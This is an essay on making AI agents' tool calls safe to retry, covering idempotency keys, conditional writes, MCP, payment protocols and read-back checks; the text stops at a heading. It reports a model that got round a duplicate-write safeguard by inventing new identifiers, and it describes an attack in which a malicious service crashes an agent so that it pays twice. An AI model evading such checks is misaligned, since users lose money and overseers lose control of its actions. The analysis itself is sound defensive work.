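Repeating a sequence can do damage even when each of its steps is idempotent. Suppose an agent copies its payments file to an archive file at the end of the month and then empties the payments file. Copying twice in a row gives the same archive, and emptying an empty file does nothing. But if the framework loses its record of progress after both steps and repeats the whole sequence, it overwrites the archive with the now empty payments file and erases the month's records.

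If each step is idempotent, repeating it until it succeeds before moving to the next is safe. A framework that reruns a whole turn needs the turn as a whole to be idempotent, which is harder to check than whether each step is.

Repeating a read in the sequence can also cause trouble. Ding and colleagues give the example of a function that looks up a product's discount, deducts the discounted price from a customer's balance and writes a receipt. For a $10 product at 80% of full price, the function deducts $8 but crashes before writing the receipt. The seller then lowers the price to 60%, and the platform reruns the function. Even if a log prevents a second deduction and keeps the receipt number the same, the function reads the new discount and writes a receipt for $6 instead of $8, a mismatch that could not occur without a retry.

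Logging the discount as well fixes this, because the rerun then uses the old value. Writing the receipt twice is then harmless because both copies have the same number and amount. Some systems log every operation to avoid working out which ones need it, but this makes them slower. Flux, a tool built by Ding and colleagues, finds the operations that need logging. It achieved up to six times lower latency than systems that log everything, and exposed previously unknown problems in 12 of 27 applications. But Flux works from a program's source code, which contains every step in advance. An agent chooses its next step as it goes, so there is no comparable text to check beforehand.

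### Rewriting an action

Many actions that fail the test have a version that passes. The simplest fix is to send the final value instead of the change. "Add $240 to the total paid" becomes "set the total paid to $1,240", which the agent can repeat safely if nobody else changes the total.

Setting a total to an absolute value is safer to retry than adding to it, but riskier when several parties write to the same total. Suppose an agent needs to add $240 to a total of $1,000. It reads the total and works out $1,240, but before it writes, a second agent records a $100 payment, making the total $1,100. The first agent then sets the total to $1,240, and the $100 is lost. Fielding calls this a lost update. Increments avoid this problem because adding $240 and $100 to $1,000 gives $1,340 in either order.

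An agent can also avoid creating duplicates by choosing the name of what it creates. If the service picks the name of a new record, a repeated request produces a second record, whereas a repeated request for a record called "invoice-17" can only refer to the same one. In HTTP, a client uses PUT when it knows which resource it means and POST when the service selects the address. The name has to come from the task rather than the time of the request, so that it stays the same on a retry. In the function that Ding and colleagues analyse, the receipt number depends on the local time, so without a log a rerun would write a second receipt.

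This would also fix the append in the running example. The agent could write a separate file for each invoice, named after the invoice number, instead of adding a line to a shared file. Together the files would form the payment record, and rewriting a file with the same contents would leave the record unchanged.

### A conditional write on the payments file

If the record has to stay in one file, the agent can use a conditional write, which takes effect only if the file's version hasn't changed since the agent read it. Suppose the payments file is at version 7 and lists invoices 15 and 16. The agent reads it, adds a line for invoice 17, and asks the service to replace the file with the new text only if the file is still at version 7. The service checks the version and replaces the text in one indivisible step, then raises the version to 8.

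Write the file's state as (v, t), where v is the version and t the text, and let s be the new text. The service follows this rule:

- if v = 7, the state becomes (8, s);
- if v ≠ 7, the state stays (v, t).

This is the alternating bit receiver's rule with a counter in place of the bit. Since the counter never returns to 7, a repeat does nothing even if other changes come in between. The table shows what happens when the request times out and the agent sends the same request again.

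| Before the retry arrives | Version found | Retry | Line for invoice 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network lost the request | 7 | Accepted | Present once |
| The service made the change, but the reply was lost | 8 | Refused | Present once |
| The original request is still on its way | 7 | Accepted, and the original is refused later | Present once |
| A bookkeeper corrected invoice 16 before the request could take effect | 8 | Refused | Missing |
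| The service made the change, then a bookkeeper corrected invoice 16 | 9 | Refused | Present once, correction intact |

In HTTP, the server sends the version as a tag, and the client returns it in the If-Match header. If the current version is different, the server must not carry out the request and can answer with status 412, "Precondition Failed". The agent may get this answer whether or not its line is in the file. As Jeffries pointed out to the working group, a 412 by itself means only that the conditions of that one request did not hold.

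HTTP also lets the server report success if the change seems to have been made already. This saves a lone client some work but is risky when several clients make similar changes. If two agents both try to raise a counter from 4 to 5, the server could tell both that they succeeded, and one increment would be lost.

After a refusal, the agent has to read the file. If the line for invoice 17 is there, the agent is finished. If the file is at version 8 without the line, someone else made the change from 7 to 8, and the agent can add its line to the current text and make a new request conditional on version 8. The original request can no longer take effect, because it depends on version 7, which will never return. This meets the condition that Liu and colleagues set for a retry without a key, whereas an ordinary read that shows no line does not. At version 9 or later, a missing line is less conclusive,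 since a bookkeeper may have deleted it on purpose. The agent would need the file's history to find out.

This works only if version tags never repeat. Some services compute the tag from the file's contents, so if a bookkeeper deletes the line for invoice 17, the file gets its old tag back. A delayed copy of the agent's request would then match that tag and restore the line, just as the delayed frame in the "book" example matched a bit that had flipped back.

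A conditional write protects only the file. The agent can record the $240 payment exactly once and still pay it twice, because checking the file's version does not prevent a second transfer to the supplier. The payment request lacks an identifier that would show whether it has already been processed. In Helland's example, withdrawing a billion dollars is not idempotent, but processing "withdrawal 'XYZ'" for a billion dollars if it has not already been processed is.

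## Idempotency keys and how a service recognises a repeat

An idempotency key gives a payment request such an identifier. The agent's software generates a string and sends the same string with the $240 payment and every retry. Many web services accept the key in an HTTP header called Idempotency-Key.

### The algorithm

Call the key K. For each key, the service stores the parameters of the request, a status ("running" or "finished") and, eventually, the response. A request with key K goes through these steps:

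1. The service looks up K. If it finds a finished record, it returns the stored response and does nothing else.
2. If it finds no record, it reserves the key by creating a record marked "running".
3. It moves the money, stores the response and marks the record "finished", all in one atomic step. An atomic step happens completely or not at all, even if the server crashes partway through.
4. It returns the response.

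The service must also look up the key and reserve it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrive together, the service could find no record for either and pay twice. A database can prevent this by refusing a second record with the same key, so only one of the two requests can create a record.

Leaving aside crashes and simultaneous copies, write the service's state as (R, b), where R is the set of keys it has processed and b is the payer's balance. On receiving a request with key K to pay an amount a, the service follows this rule:

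- if K is not in R, the state becomes (R with K added, b − a);
- if K is in R, the state stays (R, b).

Like the alternating bit receiver's rule, this keeps a repeat from being treated as new, but the protection lasts longer. The receiver's bit flips back with the next new frame, whereas K stays in R no matter how many other payments the service makes.

### How a key differs from a sequence number

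Unlike TCP's sequence numbers, keys have no order, so the service has to remember each one separately. It must also store the response to each request, because an agent that repeats a payment request needs the payment's reference and status. An ARQ receiver doesn't need to store its acknowledgements, which contain little beyond a number that it can easily produce again. A service that handles 1,000 writes a second and keeps their records for 24 hours holds 86.4 million records, or about 86 gigabytes at one kilobyte each. Keeping them for 30 days takes about 2.6 terabytes. A payment company can afford that much storage, but the volume explains why services delete old keys.

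### A repeat that arrives while the first is running

Suppose the framework times out after thirty seconds on a payment that takes forty, then retries. The service finds the key's record marked "running". It has no response to return yet and must not start a second payment, so it can either hold the retry until the first request finishes or reject it for now.

If a repeat arrives while the first request is still in progress, Stripe rejects it with status 409, "Conflict". Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says the client should then wait and retry with the same key and parameters, because a new key can start a second operation. An agent that took "conflict" to mean the payment had failed, and retried with a new key, could easily pay twice.

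If the server crashes after reserving K, the record may stay at "running" indefinitely, and every retry will get a 409. The service could release any reservation older than a minute, but like a client after a timeout, it can't tell whether the worker that made the reservation has crashed or is just slow.

Numbering the reservations solves this problem. Say the first worker holds reservation 1 for K, and after a minute the service gives K to a second worker as reservation 2. The atomic step that moves the money also checks that the worker's reservation is the current one. If the first worker resumes late, its step fails without moving any money. This works only if the money moves inside that step, which is a serious restriction for a service that relies on a third party to move it.

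### The same key with different parameters

Suppose an agent sends a $240 payment, notices that the invoice is for $260, and sends the corrected amount under the same key. A service that checked only the key would return the stored response, and the agent might conclude that it had paid $260. An ARQ receiver makes the same mistake if a sender reuses a sequence number for new contents. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a safeguard that ARQ lacks, which is to compare the parameters with those of the original request and return an error if they differ.

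The comparison also catches changes that don't matter, so Stripe rejects a retry if the model has reworded the payment's description. This prevents a second payment, but the agent still can't tell whether the first went through. Retrying with a new key would avoid the error but might pay the supplier again. Stripe advises establishing that the original request neither succeeded nor is still running before sending a changed request under a new key.

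These are Stripe's rules, and other services may have different ones. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, is a draft of a common standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the Internet's standards. In earlier versions of the draft, a server should answer a repeat with status 409 if the original request is still running and 422 if the parameters have changed. Version 08, from October 2026, is still a working group document.

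### Stored failures

The stored response may be an error. In version 1 of its API, which covers most of its services, Stripe saves the status and body of the first response even if the request fails, provided it had begun executing the request. It does not save earlier errors, such as those for invalid parameters or too many requests, so the client can fix the problem and try again.

Status 500, a server error, is the difficult case. Stripe treats its outcome as indeterminate because the operation may have had side effects before it failed. A retry with the same key returns the saved 500. After an incident, Stripe tries to reconcile failed operations and notifies the client's server of anything this creates, but the saved response does not change. An agent could therefore keep retrying for hours and receive the same error for a payment that has since gone through, although the key would still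 prevent a second payment.

Version 2 handles failures differently, as Stripe's *API v2 overview* explains.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat after a success | Returns the saved response | Makes no new changes and returns an updated response |
| Repeat after a failure | Returns the saved error, if execution had begun | Runs the failed work again and returns the new response |
| Period in which Stripe recognises a repeat | At least 24 hours | 30 days |
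| Requests that accept keys | POST | POST and DELETE |

Version 2 suits an agent better, because repeating the request can complete an unfinished payment. If completion is no longer possible, Stripe returns an error stating the reason. This makes the service more complicated, because it must track how far the failed attempt got so it can continue without repeating any part of it.

A simpler design saves only successful responses. Whop, a platform for selling digital products, stores the response for 24 hours when a request succeeds. If a service saves nothing after a failure, the agent can try again under the same key, but this is safe only if the failed request had no effect. A service that transferred money and then failed while preparing its reply would transfer the money again on the retry.

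### When the service forgets the key

Once Stripe deletes a version 1 key, it treats a request that reuses the key as new. Stripe therefore tells clients to stop retrying an unresolved operation 24 hours after the original request. After that, a retry with either the old key or a new one could repeat the operation, so the client has to find out what happened another way, if necessary by asking Stripe's support staff.

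TCP has a comparable limit, since it reuses a sequence number only after old copies should have left the network. But the timing of an agent's last retry depends on the agent rather than the network. Suppose an agent sends a payment at 5 p.m. on Friday, the reply is lost, and the framework resumes the task and retries at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. Under version 1, the retry may cause a second payment even with the same key and parameters, while version 2 would recognise the repeat. Agents that wait for human approval or restart from a saved state are more likely to have this problem than a library that retries three times in ten seconds.

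A framework that keeps the key should therefore also keep the time of the first attempt. Stripe marks a replayed response with the header "Idempotent-Replayed: true", so when a successful retry returns this header, the framework can detect that the original request had already gone through and only the reply was missing.

### Why resending under one key works

Li proves that an agent acts exactly once if the service is suitable and the agent resends its request under the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. The result covers redelivery and all four outcomes that a timeout can hide.

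Let n be the number of times the payment takes effect. The proof has two halves.

- **n ≤ 1.** Every copy of the request carries K, including the first attempt, the retries, any copy that the transport duplicates and any that arrives late. The service executes K at most once.
- **n ≥ 1.** The agent stops only when it receives an acknowledgement, and the service sends one only if the payment has taken effect.

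Together these give n = 1. A late commit does no harm because the copies can arrive in either order. If the retry overtakes the original, the service pays the supplier on the retry. When the original arrives, the service finds a finished record and doesn't pay again. If a batch of three invoices stops after two are paid, the retry pays only the third.

Li states the assumptions about the service: it executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The proof also needs several things that are easy to miss:

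- **The first attempt carries the key.** An agent that adds a key only when it retries gives the service no way to connect the two requests. In Li's trials with late commits, 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key led to a duplicate.
- **Separate payments have separate keys.** If next month's $240 payment reuses K, the service will treat it as a repeat and not pay.
- **The record outlasts every copy.** Stripe's 24-hour limit satisfies this only if the agent stops in time.
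- **An acknowledgement means success.** A saved 500 is the original outcome, but it doesn't show that the payment took effect. An agent that resends until it receives a success may never stop.
- **Messages eventually get through.** The agent must keep trying, and at least one request and one reply must arrive.

The first half of the proof doesn't depend on the last two assumptions. If the agent gives up, or receives the same error every time, it may leave the supplier unpaid, but its retries still can't pay the supplier twice.

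### When the payment and the record come apart

The phrase "executes each key at most once" leaves out most of what the service has to do. If the service moves the money and updates the key's record in two separate steps, it can crash after completing only one of them.

| Order of the steps | What a retry finds after the crash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, then create the record | No record | The service pays twice |
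| Create a finished record, then pay | A finished record | The service reports a payment it never made |
| Reserve the key, pay, then mark the record "finished" | A record marked "running" | The service doesn't know whether it has paid |

The third order is the safest because the service can at least detect that something went wrong. But like the agent after a timeout, it can't tell whether the payment happened, because the record looks the same whether the service crashed just before the payment or just after it.

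If the balances and the keys are in the same database, the service can update both in one transaction. The database then keeps both changes or neither, so when a client retries after a crash, the service finds either a completed payment with its response or no payment at all.

*Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015) describes RIFL, which recognises repeated requests within the storage system itself, even when data is spread over many servers. Each request carries an identifier made up of a client number and a sequence number. When a server changes an object, it atomically logs the new value and a completion record containing the request's identifier and result, so recovery after a crash restores both or neither. If the system moves the object to another server, the completion record moves with it, so the new server can find the record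 when a retry arrives.

RIFL also has a better rule for deleting old records than a fixed 24-hour limit. Each request includes the lowest sequence number for which the client is still waiting for a reply, and the server can delete that client's records below this number, since the client will never resend those requests. Each client also holds a lease that it must renew, so if a client disappears, the servers can delete its remaining records once the lease runs out. All this added 530 nanoseconds to a write that otherwise took 13.5 microseconds, or about 4%. Keeping records of requests is therefore no great obstacle, at least when the action is a change to the service's own data.

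### When the tool passes the request on

Many tools rely on another service to carry out the action. Suppose the agent's payment tool accepts keys but makes payments through a bank whose interface doesn't accept them. The tool reserves K and sends the bank a request to pay $240, but the bank's reply never arrives. No transaction can cover both the tool's database and the bank's, so the tool can't make the payment and the record atomic. As a result, it can't determine whether the bank made the payment, just as an agent calling the bank directly couldn't.

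The key still does some good. Once the tool has recorded a result, further retries by the agent never reach the bank. To see how much this helps, suppose each link loses 1% of replies and the tool, like the agent, resends until it gets one. The average number of payments per invoice is then:

- 1/(0.99 × 0.99), or about 203 surplus payments per 10,000 invoices, if neither the tool nor the bank recognises repeats;
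- 1/0.99, or about 101 surplus payments, if only the tool does;
- exactly 1 if both do and the tool sends the bank the same key each time.

So a key at the tool removes half of the duplicates in this example, and only a key at the bank removes the rest. If the bank doesn't accept keys, the tool can avoid a double payment by never resending after an ambiguous outcome. It should then report the outcome as unknown rather than failed, because the agent or a person may respond to a reported failure by starting another payment.

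An agent calling a tool can't tell which of these designs it uses. The tool may advertise support for idempotency keys and keep careful records, but its guarantee may cover only its own database. Preventing a duplicate effect depends on whether every service involved in producing that effect recognises a repeat.

### What the Model Context Protocol offers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard idempotency key. In MCP's *Tools*, a tool call consists mainly of the tool's name and its arguments. The call also has a request identifier, but this is used only to match a reply to its request. MCP's *Key Changes* for the July 2026 revision lists no new field that would link a retry to the original call.

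The NSA guidance from May 2026 notes that MCP leaves idempotency to the underlying specifications for message queues and for JSON-RPC, the format of MCP's messages. JSON-RPC provides a request identifier, but it changes on every retry, so a service can't use it to recognise a repeat.

If a client times out and closes the stream on which it expects the response, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat this as a cancellation. The server should stop work as soon as practical and must not send any more messages about the request, but it doesn't have to undo anything. A payment already under way can therefore still go through, and the server is not allowed to report it on that request.

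The protocol does describe one kind of retry in detail. If a tool needs more information, such as a user's confirmation, the server ends the call with a request for input. The client then resends the original call with the answer and a new identifier. The server can attach a string, called requestState, which the client must return unchanged.

This string resembles an idempotency key, and the server can bind it to one user and one request and give it a short lifetime. But Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) warns that these measures don't guarantee single use. If a user confirms a $240 payment and the client sends the confirmation twice, both copies may be valid. A server that must act on the confirmation only once has to keep its own record.

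MCP also lets a server label its tools. One label, idempotentHint, indicates whether a client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. It is false by default, and a March 2026 post from the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives "Safe to retry on failure" as an example of what a client might conclude when it is true. The label is advisory. Many servers don't supply labels, and clients must not trust labels from servers they don't already trust. The post recommends enforcing any guarantees elsewhere, such as in the transport or the software that runs the tool.

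A payment tool that takes a key as an argument can reasonably be labelled idempotent, since a second call with the same arguments has no further effect. But the label doesn't identify which argument is the key, so a framework may let the model generate a new key for a retry. It also doesn't show how long the server stores keys, or whether the bank behind the tool recognises repeats.

*wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), a proposed change to MCP's official Python library, would have added an idempotencyKey field to tool calls and an option to retry with the same key after a timeout. A maintainer closed the proposal the same day, 24 March 2026, because the library can't introduce fields that the protocol doesn't define. The maintainer added that the project had earlier deferred keys to a future proposal, which nobody had yet submitted. MarlzRana had intended the code only as a demonstration for a group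 discussing financial services.

### Keys in payment protocols for agents

Handling duplicates matters more in protocols designed for payments. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in 2025 to let agents buy from online shops, defines an Idempotency-Key header for checkout requests. Stripe already used this approach.

The x402 protocol, which Coinbase introduced the same year, lets a program pay for a web request with digital currency. To pay in USDC, a dollar-backed currency, on Ethereum and similar blockchains, the payer can sign an authorisation that specifies the amount, the recipient, a validity period and a nonce, which is a random number that can be used only once. In a single blockchain transaction, the program that manages USDC moves the money and marks the nonce as used, so either both happen or neither does. Anyone can therefore resubmit the same authorisation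 without moving the money twice.

The nonce stops a transfer from being repeated, but it doesn't stop an agent from paying twice for the same purchase. Suppose an agent pays for a report and the connection breaks before the report arrives. If the agent sends the same authorisation again, the currency's program will refuse it as already used. If the seller has kept a record of the sale, it can recognise the buyer and deliver the report. Otherwise, it may ask for payment again, and the agent will pay twice if it signs a new authorisation with a new nonce.

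## When a second request counts as the same action

The agent in the last example paid twice for one report because its second authorisation had a new nonce. Idempotency keys have the same limit, because a service treats two requests as one action if their keys match and as two if the keys differ, whatever the sender meant.

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) distinguish an action from the requests to perform it. Paying invoice 17 is a logical operation, and each request to pay it is an attempt. A retry is a second attempt at the same logical operation, so the key has to identify the operation and stay the same across attempts.

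Ordinary client code can easily resend a saved request with its key. Stripe's Ruby library does this automatically, according to the company's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*. But when a language model writes the retry itself, its memory of the first attempt may be the only link between the two requests, and an agent can lose that memory.

### An agent that forgets it has paid

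Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that it can return to after an error. Returning to one rewinds the conversation but does not undo anything the agent has done outside it.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob with a random reference number, then calls a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed response, which crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent sends another $500 with a new reference number. The bank has no record of that number, so it accepts the second transfer, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Bob could do this repeatedly, and each transfer would look legitimate in the bank's records.

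The researchers tested this with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, using its built-in checkpoint feature and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The bank was a simulated tool that recognised repeat requests by their reference number. The agent made a second transfer in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without one.

Zheng and colleagues blame the way models write slightly different requests each time. Even at a model's most predictable setting, rounding differences inside the processor can change its output. But the experiment doesn't show how much this matters. The reference number was generated at random each time, so the bank would have treated the second request as new even if the rest had been identical. A conventional program that generated its key after the checkpoint would fail in the same way. The trials without a restore don't show this either, since an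 agent that still has a record of the payment has no reason to pay again. A more informative test would have saved the reference number outside the checkpoint and counted how often the agent still changed the request.

It also matters whether the checkpoint was saved before or after the action. In a live test in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), an agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK made one charge, and a new process then restored the saved session. The session already contained the charge, and the agent did not repeat it. This was a single observation, but it suggests that the danger comes from restoring a state saved before the action.

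### Two ways for a key to be wrong

Write a(r) for the action that request r is meant to carry out, and k(r) for its key. A method of making keys is correct if, for any two requests r and s,

k(r) = k(s) exactly when a(r) = a(s).

A service that uses keys to recognize repeated requests will act twice if a retry carries a new key. It will also suppress an action that someone wanted if a request for a different action reuses an earlier key.

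Suppose an agent sends a café the same coffee order twice. The second order may be a retry, which the café should ignore, or it may be for another coffee that the user wants. The request is identical in both cases, so no method that uses only its contents can avoid both filling retries and ignoring new orders. The receiver of the word "book" needed numbers for the same reason, to tell a resent "o" from a second one.

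Featonby (2021) notes in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* that a customer who sends Amazon two identical requests for a virtual server may want two servers. Amazon therefore prefers callers to supply an identifier that shows their intent.

### Five methods, four cases

The table compares five ways of deciding whether two coffee orders are the same action. It shows how many coffees the café makes under each, assuming that the first order always succeeds, that both orders belong to one task, and that the café's service stores keys long enough. A time bucket is a fixed interval of clock time, such as 9:00 to 9:05.

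| Method | Exact resend (should be 1) | Reworded resend (should be 1) | Two intended purchases (should be 2) | Exact resend in the next time bucket (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random key for each attempt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hash of the request | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hash of the request and the time bucket | 1 | 2 | 1 in the same bucket, otherwise 2 | 2 |
| Key fixed by the framework for each intended action | 1 | 1, if the framework knows it is a retry | 2, if the framework knows that the user wants two | 1 |
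| Model compares the two requests | 1 | 1, if the model judges correctly | 1, unless the model has evidence beyond the requests | 1 |

Random keys are fine if the client creates one per action and saves it for retries, but a new key for each attempt gives no protection against duplicates. Shopify, which runs software for online shops, recommends random keys because they are unlikely to collide.

### Hashing the request

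A hash is a short string computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and any change almost certainly gives a different one. *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance on building agents, advises developers to create a key by hashing the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request body. It warns against using timestamps and random identifiers generated during the retry, and says that most teams go wrong in creating keys. It also tells developers to pass the key, or one derived from it, to any agent that takes over part of the work.

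This helps after a crash, because the framework can recompute the key without having saved it. But AWS's claim that the same operation always produces the same key holds only if the request body stays the same. If the model changes "no sugar" to "without sugar", the café receives a new key and makes a second coffee. And if the user wants two identical coffees in one workflow, both orders get the same key.

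Amazon's documentation for its message queue service, SQS, covers both problems. *When to provide a message deduplication ID in Amazon SQS* tells senders to supply their own identifier when identical messages must count as separate, or when messages that differ, for example in a retry counter, must count as duplicates.

One way to catch reworded repeats is to hash only the fields that matter. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which each tool lists the input fields that make up its key. A café's ordering tool could include the drink and the size but leave out the note to the barista. The service then catches some repeats that it would have missed by hashing every field. It can also suppress more wanted actions, and never fewer, because any two requests that match on every field also match on the listed ones.

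*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measured this trade-off on recorded runs of agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications. The agents wrote blocks of code that made several calls. When a block failed partway, an agent would often rewrite it and repeat calls that had already succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov checked which of the 113 duplicate writes in 30 harmful recoveries would have matched an earlier successful call if the framework had used the call's contents as the key. In a larger set of runs that included harmless recoveries, they also counted the writes that the task required but the same key would have matched to an earlier call.

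| Contents used for the key | Duplicate writes matched, of 113 | Required writes also matched |
|---|---|---|
| All arguments except login details | 96 | 250 |
| The same, without six optional settings | 96 | 254 |
| Only the target, quantities and amounts | 110 | 254 |

The strictest key would have caught 85% of the duplicates but risked blocking 250 legitimate writes, all of them operations on a shopping cart. For example, an agent that had emptied the cart after a rejected order had to add the same product again. The loosest key would have caught 14 more duplicates, mostly copies of one address that an agent had saved under different names. It would have caught them by ignoring the name and the street, so it would also treat any two new addresses as the same.

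Nobody ran the agents with these keys in place, and an agent might change its arguments after a refusal. Nearly all the evidence comes from a simulated shop, where repeating an identical operation is often legitimate. The keys would probably block fewer wanted actions in a tool for paying invoices.

### Adding the time

Including the time in the hash lets the user buy the same coffee again later. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key as

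k = hash(agent, action type, request contents, time bucket).

They don't specify how long a bucket lasts. Their software computes the key once and reuses it for its own retries, so a retry that falls in the next bucket does no harm. Crossing into the next bucket becomes a risk if the model issues a new call or a restarted framework computes the key again.

Let B be the length of a bucket. If the first request arrives at a random point in its bucket, a retry sent d seconds later falls in the next bucket with probability d/B, and the service misses the repeat. A second purchase that the user wants g seconds later falls in the same bucket with probability 1 − g/B, and the service suppresses it. (Both formulas assume that the delay is no longer than the bucket.) Take a retry after 30 seconds and a second purchase after two minutes:

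| Bucket length | Chance of missing the retry | Chance of suppressing the second purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 10% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 97% |

The service can avoid the boundary problem by starting the window at the first request. AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS* describes how SQS can hash the body of each message and drop repeats within five minutes. With this window, the café would always recognise the retry after 30 seconds, but it would also always drop the second order after two minutes. A window works well only if retries arrive within it and genuine repeat purchases arrive after it. Agents' retries often arrive too late because an agent may wait hours for a person's approval before resuming.

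### Letting the framework fix the key

Li recommends that the framework assign one key to each intended action and replace any key that the model supplies on a retry. How well this works depends on who starts the retry.

If the framework resends a stored request, it can reuse the key. If it resumes a workflow after a crash, it can build the key from the step's position in the workflow. A practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, *exactly once was hard before your agent could retry itself* (2026), suggests combining the workflow's identifier, the step number and the tool's name. The wording of the request then doesn't affect the key.

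Step numbers suit a fixed workflow better than an agent that chooses its own steps. If step 4 times out and the model tries again, the retry may be step 5 and get a new key. After a restore, two different actions can get the same key. Suppose the agent paid invoice 17 at step 4, crashed, and was restored to a point before that step. If it then tries to pay invoice 18 at step 4, the key is the same, and a service that doesn't compare parameters reports success and leaves invoice 18 unpaid.

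The hardest case is when the model makes a new tool call after a timeout, and the framework has to determine whether that call is a retry. The framework could prompt the model to identify the earlier call, but the evidence is mixed on whether models do this reliably.

Liu and colleagues told models which key the original request had used and that other keys would not prevent a duplicate. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the original key in all 40 decisions when the prompt contained no other key. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the original in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the invalid one in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the prompt called the same invalid key an "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. Two other models in the same family, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. A misleading label can therefore keep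 some models from using the right key, but a framework that keeps keys out of the prompt removes this risk.

Choosing between two keys is also easier than recognising that a rewritten call belongs to an earlier action. In a pilot with 17 AppWorld episodes, Trofimov and Novikov gave the small open model gpt-oss-20b a tool for making writes. The model had to label each write with an identifier, and if it reused an identifier, the tool returned the stored result. The model did harm in 5 episodes with the tool and 6 without it. Because the model had made many writes without using the tool, the researchers blocked such writes, but it then did harm in 7 episodes. It kept giving new identifiers to repeated work. In another condition, the researchers set the identifiers of the earlier calls themselves, and the tool reported three conflicts when the model tried to repeat finished work. The model got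 around all three by inventing a new identifier.

The pilot used one small model and one prompt, so it can't show how common this is. Trofimov and Novikov also cite a study by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. By contrast, the agents in Li's trials almost always reused a key they had sent with the first attempt. Those agents could still see the first request, which makes reuse much easier than after a crash or a rewrite.

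### Letting a model judge

Zheng and colleagues propose a different defence, also called ACRFence, in which a second model decides whether two requests mean the same thing. A program between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible call. After a restore, the second model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore fields that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that express intent, such as the amount and the recipient. If the calls matched, the program would return the recorded response without repeating the action. If they differed, it would block the new call and show the agent the earlier one. The agent could then go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch of work.

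This design handles rewording without requiring anyone to list the important fields of each tool. It also runs only after a restore, when a matching request is much more likely to be a repeat than in normal use. But the researchers did not implement it, so its error rate is unknown. They acknowledge that the judging model could misclassify calls and that an attacker could try to deceive it. The coffee problem would also remain, since nothing in two identical orders shows whether the user wanted both.

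### Which error costs more

Let p be the probability that a second request is a repeat, D the cost of carrying out a duplicate, and S the cost of suppressing a wanted action. Blocking the request is cheaper on average if pD > (1 − p)S, which is the same as

p > S / (D + S).

Suppose paying an invoice twice costs $60 in staff time to recover the money, and missing a payment costs a $20 late fee. The service should then block the second request if there is more than a 25% chance that it is a repeat. Now suppose the agent is alerting an engineer to an outage. A duplicate alert costs perhaps $1 in lost time, but blocking a second, separate alert could cost $1,000. Blocking then makes sense only if the chance of a repeat is above 99.9%. A tool that sends alerts should therefore require stronger evidence of a repeat than one that makes payments.

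Wrongly suppressing a request also does more harm when nobody notices. If the service returns the stored response to the first coffee order, the agent will report that two coffees are on the way. If the service returns an error instead, the agent can at least detect that only one order went through. It can then order the second coffee, whereas it may be unable to cancel a duplicate. For an expensive action, the safest response to a doubtful match is to hold the request and check with the user or a record that the framework keeps. The check should not rely on the model, since the model in the pilot responded to conflicts by changing the identifier.

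### Who knows what the action is

Only the user can say how many coffees to buy, but for many business tasks the user's instruction contains an identifier, such as an invoice number. A key built from "pay invoice 17" stays the same after a rewording, a restore or a handover to another agent. But if the user has agreed to pay the invoice in two instalments of $120, each payment needs its own key.

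The framework is the best place to record whether two requests are the same action, though someone has to supply the user's intent. It can create a key when the user approves an action, save the key outside the checkpoint before sending anything, and attach it to every attempt. In the transfer to Bob, the framework could have tied one reference number to the user's instruction to send $500. After the restore, the bank would have received the same number and refused to pay again, even if the model had worded the request differently.

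The model has to interpret the instruction, and it may be the only part of the system with information about the reason for a particular call. It can label a call as a retry of an earlier one. But it is a poor place to store the idempotency key, because a restore can erase the key and the model may generate a new one when it rewrites a request.

Even a well-kept key prevents repeats only at services that share a record of it. If the bank transfer times out and the agent pays by card instead, the card company has no record of the transfer. The framework can recognise that both requests are meant to pay invoice 17, but it has to find out whether the transfer went through before it allows the card payment.

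## Checking what happened before retrying

After a timeout, the framework can often check whether the action went through. When the $240 payment for invoice 17 times out, the framework can list recent payments to the supplier and pay again only if this one is missing. This check, called a read-back, works even with a service that doesn't accept idempotency keys, as long as the service lets callers look up their past actions.

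### The algorithm

Mansoor and colleagues built this into a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools. Each tool comes with a check that returns true, false or unknown. For the payment, the wrapper works like this:

1. It sends the request with an idempotency key, which helps only if the service accepts keys.
2. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, it passes that on to the model.
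3. If the outcome is ambiguous, it waits briefly and runs the check.
4. If the check returns true, the wrapper reports success without paying again. If it returns false, the wrapper resends the request with the same key. If it returns unknown, the wrapper waits longer and checks again.
5. When it has used up its attempts, it reports failure.

The last step is weak because the outcome may still be unknown. As published, the algorithm also reports failure after its final retry, even if that retry succeeded. Returning "unknown" would be safer.

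### What the check has to test

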